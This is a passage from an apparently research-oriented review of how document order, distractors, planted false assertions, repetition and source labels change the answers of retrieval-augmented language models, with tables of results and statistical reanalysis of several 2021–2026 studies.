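With weak distractors, the best and worst places for the answer differ by 3.7 points. A strong distractor has a larger effect. The average over places 1, 2 and 4, which have values in all three rows, falls from 79.9 percent to 73.8 when a strong distractor is in third place, and to 72.5 when it is in fifth. A strong distractor therefore lowers the average by about 6 points in its least harmful place, and by a little over 1 more in its most harmful place.

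Qwen had the strongest position bias of the four models in this study. The other three, Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, were less affected by the position of the answer, although a strong distractor did more harm at the ends for them too. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the Llama models to counter position bias, which was well known by then. They also point to the models' memory, since a model that has memorized the answer can give it wherever the passage appears. Without any documents, the largest Llama answered 92 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly. On PopQA, where the models had memorized much less, the three smaller models were more sensitive to position.

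### Rearranging real search results

A real search system can't control how many of its passages contain the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues therefore took the top five passages from a real retrieval pipeline, on a fresh sample of 1,500 questions, and compared five ways of arranging them:

- ranked order, with the top passage first and therefore furthest from the question, which came at the end of the prompt
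- reversed order, with the top passage next to the question
- random order
- "best places", which put the top-ranked passages where the earlier test had found the highest accuracy (for Qwen, fifth place, then first, fourth, third and second)
- "safest places", which put them where a strong distractor had done the least harm

The accuracies, in percent, for a dense retriever with a reranker were:

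| Model | Ranked | Reversed | Random | Best places | Safest places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No arrangement differed significantly from random order. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that this is because a good retriever ranks both useful passages and strong distractors highly. Moving the top-ranked passages to favoured positions then makes both more influential, and the effects roughly cancel.

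They repeated the test with ten passages and with weaker retrievers, and found one exception. When Qwen was given ten passages from the dense retriever without a reranker, "best places" scored 71.0 percent and random order 68.9 percent, a statistically significant difference. This is probably not important, because there were 56 comparisons with random order across all the settings, and about three would look significant by luck alone at the usual 5 percent threshold.

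In the same results, reversed order beat ranked order in 12 of the 14 combinations of model, retriever and list length, by about one point on average. This suggests that placing the top passage next to the question may help slightly. However, the researchers did not test this pattern, and the combinations share questions, so they are weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would be.

The results for the largest Llama are limited evidence about the effect of document order. Averaged over the three collections, it answered about 72 percent of questions correctly without documents and 74 to 76 percent with them. If the documents add only a few points, rearranging them can hardly change the total by more than that. Qwen is a fairer test, because documents raised its accuracy from about 44 percent to about 70 percent.

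*Towards Order Fairness* (2026), however, reports that Llama 3.2 3B was more accurate and more consistent when the most relevant documents came at the beginning or the end. The same model appears in the table above, where the gains from rearrangement were at most about two points and not significant. The quality of the ranking could explain the difference, because moving the document ranked most relevant to a good position helps if it contains the answer but does harm if it is a strong distractor.

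### Testing every order

The tests so far compare average accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues looked at individual questions. They took five retrieved passages, including one that contained the answer, kept that passage in one place and rearranged the other four. This gives 24 orders for each place. Because the passage with the answer doesn't move, any change in the model's answer must come from the order of the other four.

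They report a "perturbation success rate" for 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. For Llama 3 8B without any special training, the figures were:

| Place of the answer-bearing passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation success rate (percent) | 50.8 | 71.4 | 81.9 | 85.5 | 84.4 |

Zhang and colleagues define this rate ambiguously, as the proportion of "successful document-order perturbations to produce hallucination results" among the 1,000 questions. This could mean the share of questions for which at least one order led to a wrong answer, or the share of all orders that led to one.

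The rate appears to be the share of questions with at least one failing order, because the second reading doesn't fit their other results. RetRobust, an existing training method they used for comparison, averages a rate of about 75 percent over the five places. If that were the share of orders that led to a wrong answer, a model trained this way would be right only about 25 percent of the time in a random order, even with the answer in the prompt. Yet it scored 38 percent on shuffled passages from another retriever, although that test set included questions for which the search had not found the answer.

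Even on that reading, the figures may overstate the effect of order. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they excluded questions that the model got wrong in every order. If they included them, some of the 50.8 percent are failures that order didn't cause. The increase from first place to fourth is stronger evidence of an order effect, because the questions and passages were the same. The Qwen3 models showed a similar increase, and the larger ones were less sensitive.

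Zhang and colleagues also found a different best position for the answer than Cuconasu and colleagues did, but in both studies it was the one next to the question. Llama 3 did best with the answer first in Zhang and colleagues' study, which put the question before the documents, whereas Qwen 2.5 did best with it last in Cuconasu and colleagues' study, which put the question after them. The models differ too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt template. Still, advice to put the best document "first" is incomplete unless it also specifies where the question goes.

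### What happens inside the model

Zhang and colleagues ran each question with the five passages in all 120 possible orders to find where the different orders diverge. For each order, they recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt at every layer, which gives 120 vectors per layer for each question.

They then grouped the vectors from each layer with a method called spectral clustering. It begins with a similarity score for every pair of vectors $h^{(i)}$ and $h^{(j)}$,

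$$A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{1-\cos\big(h^{(i)},h^{(j)}\big)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the score falls as they diverge. The method treats the 120 vectors as points in a network, with stronger links between similar ones, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. It sets the number of groups from the data, with a minimum of two.

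In the early layers, vectors that led to different answers were mixed. In the middle layers they began to separate, and in the last layers they formed distinct groups, most with one dominant answer. To check this, the researchers generated an answer with the model from the vector nearest the centre of each group, then compared it with the answers the model gave for the rest of the group. They measured the match with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Llama 3 8B, the score was 69 at layer 8 and 84 at layer 32, the last. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 78 to 88.

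Zhang and colleagues interpret the groups as distinct reasoning paths, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The model computes the first word of its answer from the final vector, so final vectors that lead to different answers must differ. The separation begins in the middle layers, which is more informative because it suggests that the order affects how the model combines the passages, not just its choice between two almost equally likely words at the end. Requiring at least two groups is also a weakness, since the method will split the vectors even for a question that the model answers identically in all 120 orders.

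These groups are the starting point for Stable-RAG, a training method that belongs with the other remedies.

### Average and worst case

Cuconasu and colleagues found that rearranging documents barely changes accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues found that it can produce a wrong answer for most questions. Both can be right because Cuconasu and colleagues averaged over questions for a given arrangement, whereas Zhang and colleagues appear to count a question as a failure if any of 24 orders fails.

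Let $p$ be the average failure rate over $K$ orders, and $w$ the share of questions that fail in at least one of them, which is one minus worst-case accuracy. A question included in $w$ fails in at least one order and at most $K$, so

$$p \;\le\; w \;\le\; \min(1,\, Kp)$$

With 24 orders and an average failure rate of 3 percent, the share of questions with at least one failure can be anything from 3 to 72 percent. It is 3 percent if the same few questions fail in every order, and 72 percent if each failing question fails in just one. If every order failed independently 3 percent of the time, the share would be

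$$w = 1 - 0.97^{24} \approx 0.52$$

If failures were independent across orders, an average failure rate of 7.7 percent would be enough to produce the 85.5 percent for fourth place. But a question that fails in one order is more likely to fail in another, so the true average is probably higher, though we can't calculate how much higher from the 85.5 percent alone.

The averages in the same study are much less dramatic. Zhang and colleagues compared the original ranking with a shuffled one for seven modified versions of Llama 3 8B on three collections of questions. Shuffling lowered the scores by 0.3 to 5.7 points. Unlike Cuconasu and colleagues, they found the original ranking better in every case, possibly because their prompt puts the top-ranked passage next to the question.

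The relevant measure depends on the use. Someone who asks a question once gets one document order. If that order is effectively random, their chance of a wrong answer is the average failure rate, not 85.5 percent. An operator choosing between two fixed arrangements also mainly needs the average. The worst case matters more when several people ask the same question and need the same answer, when a system repeats a question after each update of its search index, or when someone can influence the ranking to change the answer.

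### How many questions a test needs

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from small samples. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), which tried to reproduce earlier findings on document order and prompt length, identifies the choice of questions as a major source of variation. Small sets of questions could hide or exaggerate an effect of order. The researchers repeatedly drew subsets of different sizes to find how many questions were needed for a stable trend, then used these fixed sets to test position bias in current models.

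A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose a researcher compares two positions on the same $N$ questions, and a share $d$ of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. By the usual 5 percent standard, the difference in accuracy has to exceed about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If 20 percent of answers change, this is 8.8 points with 100 questions, 5.5 points with the 256 questions in *BERAG*, and 2.3 points with the 1,500 in the tests by Cuconasu and colleagues. Many of the position effects in this section are smaller than 5 points.

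The formula also suggests how many individual answers changed in the rearrangement test. Qwen scored 2.5 points lower in ranked order than in random order, a difference that was not significant. If Cuconasu and colleagues tested all 1,500 questions together, a gap of that size could fail to reach significance only if more than a fifth of the answers had changed between right and wrong. They don't report how many changed, but a share that large would fit the instability that Zhang and colleagues found.

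*RAG-Stress* (2026) also requires comparisons between positions to include results for the same questions at each position, because dropping a question at only one position changes what the comparison measures. Its main position test moves the answer within a document while keeping the document order fixed. A test that moves whole documents does not count as a repetition of this test, so a result from one should not be used in place of a result from the other.

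*Lost in the Evidence?* also examined results from an imperfect retriever. The effects of order and prompt length depended strongly on how good the retrieval was and which model wrote the answer, and conclusions from idealized tests did not always hold with real retrieval. The researchers also re-examined a recent industry study and linked the discrepancies they found partly to its narrow set of questions and partly to its use of language models to grade answers. The concern about grading also applies to Cuconasu and colleagues, who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge both the passages and the answers. A judge's errors would create a false effect of order only if they differed between arrangements, but random errors could help to hide a small real effect.

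### Models from 2026

Most of these experiments used small open models, several of which are now old. Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models in May 2026, including six commercial ones. Two of their tests reordered retrieved text, one with two to six complete documents per question and the other with three to six shorter passages. The table gives flip rates in percent over six orders for the commercial models and two open ones.

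| Model | Documents reordered | Passages reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 24 |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 13 | 20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 26 | 23 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 27 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 29 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 41 | 72 |

No model gave stable answers throughout. More capable models generally changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 across all five of the study's tests, which also covered answer options and images. The link was weaker for complete documents, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 33 percent of questions, compared with 19 percent for InternVL3.5 8B, a small open model. The models' stated confidence also understated the risk of a changed answer by 9 to 62 percentage points.

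Some of these flips do not come from the order, because some answers change even when the order stays the same. Paruchuri and colleagues tested for this only with the two Gemini models and never with complete documents. They also compared short answers as text after standardizing the format, so some differences in wording may count as flips. The documents did not always contain the answer, and a model that has to guess may guess differently each time. With 70 to 200 questions per dataset, a gap of a few points between two models means little. The 8 percent for Gemini-Pro and the 33 percent for Sonnet are far enough apart to suggest a real difference in stability, but order alone may not explain it.

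There seem to be no published tests of document order yet for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The closest evidence comes from *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which measured the effect of extra pages. Its collection contains 15,000 questions that people wrote about charts, tables and complex layouts in real PDF files. On a test set of 1,452 questions, nine models received the pages containing the evidence, the top three pages from a retriever, or the whole document. For documents longer than eight pages, the models processed the pages in batches and then combined their findings.

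| Model | Evidence pages only | Top three retrieved | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |

When the models had to work with the whole document, accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5, about 5 for GPT-6 Astra and more than 20 for Muse Glimmer. The average drop is probably smaller than it would be for long documents alone, because it includes chart questions, which come from single-page files.

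The three newest models lost more with retrieved pages than with the whole document, mainly because the retriever missed necessary pages. When it found them all, the gap was small for GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models. The older Gemini 2.5 models still lost a lot, and often cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. For the strongest models, missing pages therefore appear to be a bigger problem than irrelevant pages alongside the right ones.

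That doesn't establish that the order of the pages has stopped mattering to these models, because Sourati and colleagues did not vary it.

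## Experiments in which a document is false or the documents disagree

To test how a model responds to a false document, researchers change a document's text rather than its position, so that it supports an answer the model would not otherwise give. The model's answer then depends partly on what it learned in training, on the prompt's instructions for handling conflicts, and on features that have little to do with truth, such as how often a claim appears.

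### Substituted answers

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, and replaced that answer throughout the document with another one. A passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, for example, now named Taiwan. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. Then they counted how often it gave the original answer ($p_o$) or the substitute ($p_s$) after the change:

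$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The higher this *memorization ratio*, the more often the model returns to its memory when the document contradicts it.

The experiments used T5, an early text-generating model, trained with one retrieved passage per question. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and it gave the original answer in up to 20 percent. A version trained on questions about news gave the original answer in up to 75 percent. Many answers matched neither the original nor the substitute, and these were usually wrong. Larger versions of T5 gave the original answer more often relative to the substitute.

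A low ratio is harder to interpret. It can mean that the model follows documents, but *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that it can also mean the model never learned the original answer.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with a model that can take in 100 passages at once, and substituted the answer in all of them. On Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 14.1 percent when the model was trained and tested with one passage, and 3.6 percent with 100. They attribute the difference to the quality of the retrieved text. The correct answer appeared in the single passage for about half the questions, and somewhere in the 100 passages for nearly 90 percent.

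Another of their results suggests that this matters mainly during training. A version trained with 100 passages but tested with only one had a ratio of 1.5 percent. It seems that a model learns to rely on documents if they usually contain the answer during training, and then relies even on a single false one.

When Chen and colleagues changed the answer in only some of the passages, so that the documents disagreed, the model tended to give the answer that matched its memory, and its confidence barely fell.

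Later papers cite *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), by Xie and colleagues, for a similar split in large language models. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) cites it as evidence that models mostly rely on external text rather than their memory. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) cite it for models' tendencies to favour text that matches their memory and to follow the majority when documents disagree.

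### One false assertion in an otherwise true document

*RAG-Stress* applies a stricter version of this design to recent models. For each question, the researchers prepared a passage that supports the correct answer and a copy in which one assertion supports a particular wrong answer. They also asked each model the question without documents. If $K_M$ is the set of questions that model $M$ answered correctly unaided, $a_q^{*}$ the correct answer to question $q$, $a_q^{-}$ the planted wrong answer and $\hat a_q$ the model's answer with the edited passage, the misleading rate is

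$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{1}{|K_M|}\sum_{q \in K_M} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_q \text{ matches } a_q^{-} \text{ but not } a_q^{*}\big]$$

A rate of 20 percent means that the model switched to the document's false answer on one in five of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The rate doesn't include other kinds of error.

Each model answered questions under two instructions. The first made the documents the primary source of truth, even if they "appear mistaken". The second allowed the model to use them when helpful but told it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. In one case, Llama 3 8B had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents, and the edited passage supported "Uncharted". The model switched to "Uncharted" under the first instruction and kept its original answer under the second.

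The table gives misleading rates in percent for seven models that the researchers accessed through a paid API, and averages for eight others. The trivia questions come from TriviaQA and the medical questions from the US licensing exam. Each figure is an average over three positions of the false assertion within its document.

| Model | Trivia, documents first | Trivia, memory allowed | Medical, documents first | Medical, memory allowed |
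|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 18.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.9 | 9.8 | 24.9 | 11.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.3 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.6 | 13.2 | 26.2 | 12.5 |
| HY4-Preview | 29.8 | 13.1 | 27.8 | 13.4 |
| Four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 37.0 | 24.5 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| Four search agents | 48.0 | 37.5 | 49.9 | 40.1 |

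GPT-5.6 answered 912 of the 1,000 medical questions correctly without help. When it was given a passage edited to contain a wrong answer and told to prioritize documents, it gave that wrong answer to about 195 of those 912 questions. When the instruction allowed it to rely on memory, it gave the wrong answer from the passage to about 89.

Every model abandoned correct answers more often on every set of questions when told to put documents first, which is unsurprising because it was following the instruction. It is more worrying that even the best models sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the prompt told them to keep it.

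The seven API models averaged about 26 and 12 percent under the two instructions on HotpotQA's multi-article questions, and about 19 and 9 percent on SearchQA. The rates may be higher on HotpotQA because a false intermediate fact can lead to a wrong conclusion that fits the rest of the text, but the experiment does not isolate this cause.

The search agents are models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to look things up. Here they received fixed documents and could not search. They had the highest rates, and the instruction affected them least. Their training may have taught them to rely on whatever a search returns, much as Chen and colleagues found with the 100-passage model. But the agents differ from the other models in more than their training, and each model's rate covers only the questions whose answers that model knew.

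Checks on the method mostly support the results. Human annotators found no fault in 88 percent of 1,000 edited passages, and excluding the flawed ones slightly widened the gap in results between the instructions. In a separate test with unedited passages, two models gave the planted wrong answer at most 0.3 percent of the time, so the edits must have caused nearly all the switches.

The absolute rates also depend heavily on the set-up. That separate test used 500 trivia questions and compressed versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. With memory allowed, Llama's misleading rate was 50.5 percent, compared with 26 percent in the main experiment, and Qwen's was 54.2 percent, compared with 23 percent. The gap between the two instructions was more stable. It was 14 points for Llama, compared with 12 in the main experiment, and about 10 for Qwen, compared with 11. A figure such as GPT-5.6's 8 percent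 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a deployed system would repeat a false claim, but the effect of the instruction is likely to carry over better.

### Where the false assertion stands

In the main *RAG-Stress* experiment, which kept the order of the documents fixed, the 15 systems were instructed to put documents first. Their average misleading rate on trivia was 37.0 percent when the false assertion came at the end of its document, 31.4 percent at the beginning and 30.3 percent in the middle. The other two collections gave the same ranking. Not every model followed it, and GPT-5.6's rate on trivia stayed between 19.9 and 20.7 percent regardless of the assertion's position. A follow-up with 300 questions and two models confirmed only that the end was the most harmful position, and only under the instruction to put documents first.

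The separate test on 500 questions did move the whole false passage, placing it first, second or last among three unrelated ones. With memory allowed, the misleading rate was 6 points higher for Llama and 8 points higher for Qwen when the false passage was last than when it was first. With documents first, the rate was nearly 12 points higher for Qwen, but the 4-point difference for Llama could be due to chance.

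The published template puts the question before the documents, so the most harmful position was the one furthest from the question. In the experiments by Cuconasu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the best position for a correct answer was next to the question. Nearness to the question therefore does not reliably predict which document will have the most influence.

All these tests required one short answer. A model that detected the conflict could not report it, so the misleading rate doesn't measure whether the model would have warned a user. A single correct answer without documents may also be a lucky guess. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) addresses both problems by sampling each model's unaided answer five times before introducing a contradictory passage, and then asking for a justification of two to four sentences along with the answer.

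### Repetition against independent support

Searches on disputed subjects usually return several documents on each side. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studies such groups using GroupQA, a collection of 15,058 documents and 1,635 disputed yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. To build it, Naphade had a language model write the questions, then searched the web for the positive and negative statements of each one. Two other models labelled the side that each page supported. The prompts contained the most relevant paragraph from each page, about nine per question, without its source or date.

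For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that all opposed its unaided answer. In one version the documents came from different pages, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single page. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7 | 75.6 |
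| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

In all four models, paraphrases of one document changed more answers than different documents did, but more of them were needed. The answers that changed did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. So different documents were more effective when there were only one or two, and paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a repeated statement as more truthful.

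The comparison has weaknesses. It used only 200 questions, so if a fifth of the answers differ between the two versions, the smallest differences in the table are barely large enough to rule out chance. The average question also has fewer than five documents on each side, whereas a language model can write ten paraphrases of any page, so the paraphrased sets may have been larger. Most of the different documents were also weak. The labelling models rated three quarters of the whole collection as weak evidence, with no citations, data or expert testimony.

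Repetition had less effect when the prompt began with one document on each side. The models then needed more additional documents to change their answers, and changed them less often. In this setting, different documents had more effect than paraphrases on Llama 3.1 70B, but not consistently on the smaller models. The order of the first two documents had a slight effect. Llama was 3.5 percent more likely to keep the answer it gave without documents if the document supporting that answer came first. Other researchers have tested this kind of effect directly by swapping two contradictory documents.

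### Larger models and smaller changes

Naphade also reports that larger models move less when they receive documents. The measure, called plasticity, is the average size of the change in the probability of "yes":

$$PL = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,P(\text{yes} \mid q_i, D_i) - P(\text{yes} \mid q_i)\,\big|$$

Here $D_i$ is the full set of documents for question $q_i$. The curve fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, tested on 100 questions, was $0.180\,x^{-0.097}$, where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. It gives a change of 0.18 for the smallest model and about 0.12 for the largest, and accounts for a little under half of the variation between models.

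The paper also reports a much larger difference between models, with a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. These numbers don't fit the curve, but they nearly match the change in each model's average probability of "yes", which rose from 0.681 to 0.688 for Llama and from 0.551 to 0.629 for DeepSeek. In an average, a move towards "yes" on one question cancels a move towards "no" on another, so the tenfold difference probably doesn't measure plasticity. The share of answers that changed when the models received all the documents is a better measure, at 12.1 percent for Llama and 17.1 percent for DeepSeek.

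It is also unclear whether moving less is a fault here. The documents are almost evenly split between the two sides, so it might be reasonable for a model that already has good information to keep its answer.

### Which document made the difference

Naphade tested whether a model can accurately report which of its sources mattered most. Llama 3.1 70B received all the documents for each of 200 questions and was asked to give the number of the document whose removal would have the most impact. Naphade then removed the documents one at a time and recorded which removal changed the probability of "yes" the most. The model had named that document for only 26 percent of the questions, compared with about 11 percent expected from random guessing with nine documents.

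The experiment tested one model from 2024, and removing a single document is an imperfect measure of influence. If three documents make the same point, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even if together they determined the answer. The "most important" document then leads by only a tiny margin, and naming either of the other two would count as an error. Removing a document also changes the positions of those after it. The task was also hard, because the model had to predict the result of an experiment on itself. The result is a reason to distrust a model's account of which source was decisive, but the experiment didn't test whether a cited page supports the claim next to it.

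### Who the source is

The paragraphs in GroupQA carry no publisher's name. Schuster and colleagues tested what happens when one is added. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, companies and other things, with one difference in each pair, such as the date of birth. The model could have no memory of the right answer. The sources were invented as well, so a model's attitude to a particular newspaper could not affect the result. With $A$ as one of the two conflicting answers, the researchers measured

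$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

and presented the tables in both orders to balance out position bias.

All 13 open models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, favoured information with a named source over information without one. When both tables had a source, the models generally ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Gender, age and academic titles had only small effects.

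Repetition could reverse this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against the same information from social media, presented in three ways:

| Social media side | Average shift in source preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 |
| Same table twice, from one account | 30.0 |
| One table, with two accounts named as its source | 6.2 |

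In both versions with a repeated table, every model came to favour social media over the government agency. In the third version, which had no repeated table, the models still favoured the agency, even though two accounts agreed with each other and contradicted it. Most of the effect came from repeating the text, and adding a second source made little difference.

This is cleaner evidence that repetition influences models than GroupQA provides, because the two copies are identical and the models have no prior answer. It is also more artificial, since a search system can remove exact duplicates more easily than ten pages that paraphrase the same press release. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but didn't reliably restore the original ranking.

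Asking a model which source is more credible imperfectly predicts its choices. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers to this direct question with their actual choices in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of sources. In 139 combinations, the answers showed the same preference as the choices but more strongly, while in 38 they showed the opposite preference.

### Text written by a language model

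A document's style may also matter. In 2024, *Blinded by Generated Contexts* compared passages retrieved from Wikipedia with passages that a language model had written for the question. Each prompt contained one passage of each kind, similar in length and in random order, and only one of the two led to the correct answer.

GPT-4 answered 91 percent of the Natural Questions items correctly when the generated passage was the correct one, but only 18 percent when the retrieved passage was correct. It had answered all of the questions in the second group correctly when given the retrieved passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same imbalance, and the models also favoured passages that a different model had written.

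The researchers report that the preference for generated text remained even when that text contradicted the model's memory. Memory therefore does not fully explain the preference, although a passage that GPT-4 writes will usually agree with its memory. The researchers identify two other causes. Generated passages resemble the question more closely, and they are complete, whereas a retrieval system cuts pages into pieces that may begin or end mid-explanation.

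These models are old, and the size of the effect may have changed. If such a preference persists, it could also partly explain why paraphrases succeed in GroupQA, because a language model wrote them.

### When to follow a document against memory

Longpre and colleagues count it as a success when a model adopts the edited answer, while *RAG-Stress* counts it as a failure, although the edited text is false in both tests. Longpre and colleagues use a false document to represent new information. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, names updated information as a common cause of conflict with a model's memory. When a fact has changed since training, a model that answers from memory defeats the purpose of retrieval. In *RAG-Stress*, the false document represents an ordinary error about something the model already knew.

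A simple calculation shows when each policy is better. Suppose memory is right with probability $m$ and the document with probability $r$, and that their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the document are

$$\frac{r\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-r)}$$

If documents are right 90 percent of the time and the model's memory of an obscure subject is right 60 percent of the time, the odds are six to one in favour of the document when the two disagree. On a familiar subject where memory is right 98 percent of the time, the odds are more than five to one against the document. A fixed rule of always trusting the documents, or always trusting memory, will therefore favour the less reliable source on some questions.

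*RAG-Stress* provides some evidence on the drawbacks of a fixed rule, because its 500-question test also included questions that the models got wrong without documents. Telling the models to put documents first lowered accuracy and had no measurable benefit. Given a true passage, Llama corrected 72.4 percent of its wrong answers when it was allowed to use memory and 70.4 percent when it was told to put documents first. Qwen corrected about 73 percent under both instructions. Over all 500 questions, the documents-first instruction lowered Llama's accuracy by 11.8 points when the passage was false and by 2.4 points when it was true. Qwen lost 5.7 points when the passage was false and 0.4 points, too small a loss to distinguish from zero, when it was true.

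This may not hold for other kinds of question. Trivia answers seldom change, so a model's memory has an advantage on them that it would lose on prices, office-holders or medical guidelines. A model that finished training before an election would still have the previous president's name stored as a well-known fact. The test did not include facts that had changed since training, which are the cases where the instruction to put documents first should work best.

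When neither a model's memory nor the documents can settle a question, it may be better for the model to report the disagreement or abstain. Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as an option for their invented tables, where nothing favoured either value. Without source labels, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10 percent, and only one gave it more than half. The models in GroupQA did much better when Naphade asked them directly about contradictions, and recognized about 90 percent of them. A model that doesn't mention a disagreement may therefore still be able to detect it.

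## Experiments that swap the order of two contradictory documents

Suppose the lighthouse prompt contained only the county archive, which gives 1874, and the travel site, which gives 1847. If a model gives the same year in both orders, its answer does not depend on the documents' position. If its answer changes when the documents are swapped, it is taking the year from whichever document comes first or whichever comes last.

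In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) swapped the order of contradictory documents from HealthContradict, a collection of 920 yes/no health questions. Each question comes with two web pages, one that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The pages come from general web crawls, so they often read like consumer advice rather than medical literature.

Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under five conditions: no documents, only the correct page, only the incorrect page, and both pages in each order. The prompt put the question before the documents and told the model to answer yes or no based on them. The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word instead of having the models write an answer, so random choices during generation can't explain a changed answer.

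The table gives averages over the six models. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50 percent would mean that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy (percent) | Calibration error | Right answer has higher confidence (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
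| None | 82.4 | 0.151 | 66.5 |
| Correct page only | 91.6 | 0.057 | 81.3 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5 | 0.456 | 47.7 |
| Correct page, then incorrect | 82.5 | 0.084 | 75.4 |
| Incorrect page, then correct | 71.4 | 0.168 | 65.4 |

Swapping the order of the same two pages changed average accuracy by 11.1 points. All six models did better with the correct page first, by margins from 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 19.3 for Phi-4. Only Qwen3.5-9B's margin could easily be due to chance.

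Every model scored lower than it had without documents, both when the incorrect page came first and on average over the two orders. The test's design partly explains this, because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly and the prompt instructed them to rely on the pages. On an obscure subject, two contradictory pages might still be better than none.

### From the average gap to individual questions

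The 11.1-point gap understates how many answers depended on order. Since each question has only two possible answers, a model that changes its answer must be right in one order and wrong in the other. Let $a$ be the share of questions it gets right only with the correct page first, and $b$ the share it gets right only with the correct page second. The flip rate $F$ and the accuracy gap $G$ are then

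$$F = a + b, \qquad G = a - b$$

and solving for the two shares gives

$$a = \frac{F+G}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{F-G}{2}$$

The flip rates ranged from 11.4 to 25.2 percent and averaged 18.6 percent. Given this average and the average gap of 11.1 points, $a$ is about 14.9 percent and $b$ is about 3.8 percent.

The calculation is valid only if both figures cover the same questions, and they do. For Phi-4 it gives 205 questions against 27, and a significance test on those counts reproduces the p-value that Han and colleagues report for their 920 paired answers. The same method gives this breakdown for each model, in percent of questions:

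| Model | Right in both orders | Right only with correct page first | Right only with correct page second | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 21.4 |
| Meditron3 8B (medical) | 66.6 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 16.8 |
| Phi-4 | 62.4 | 22.3 | 2.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.4 | 15.2 | 1.5 | 11.8 |
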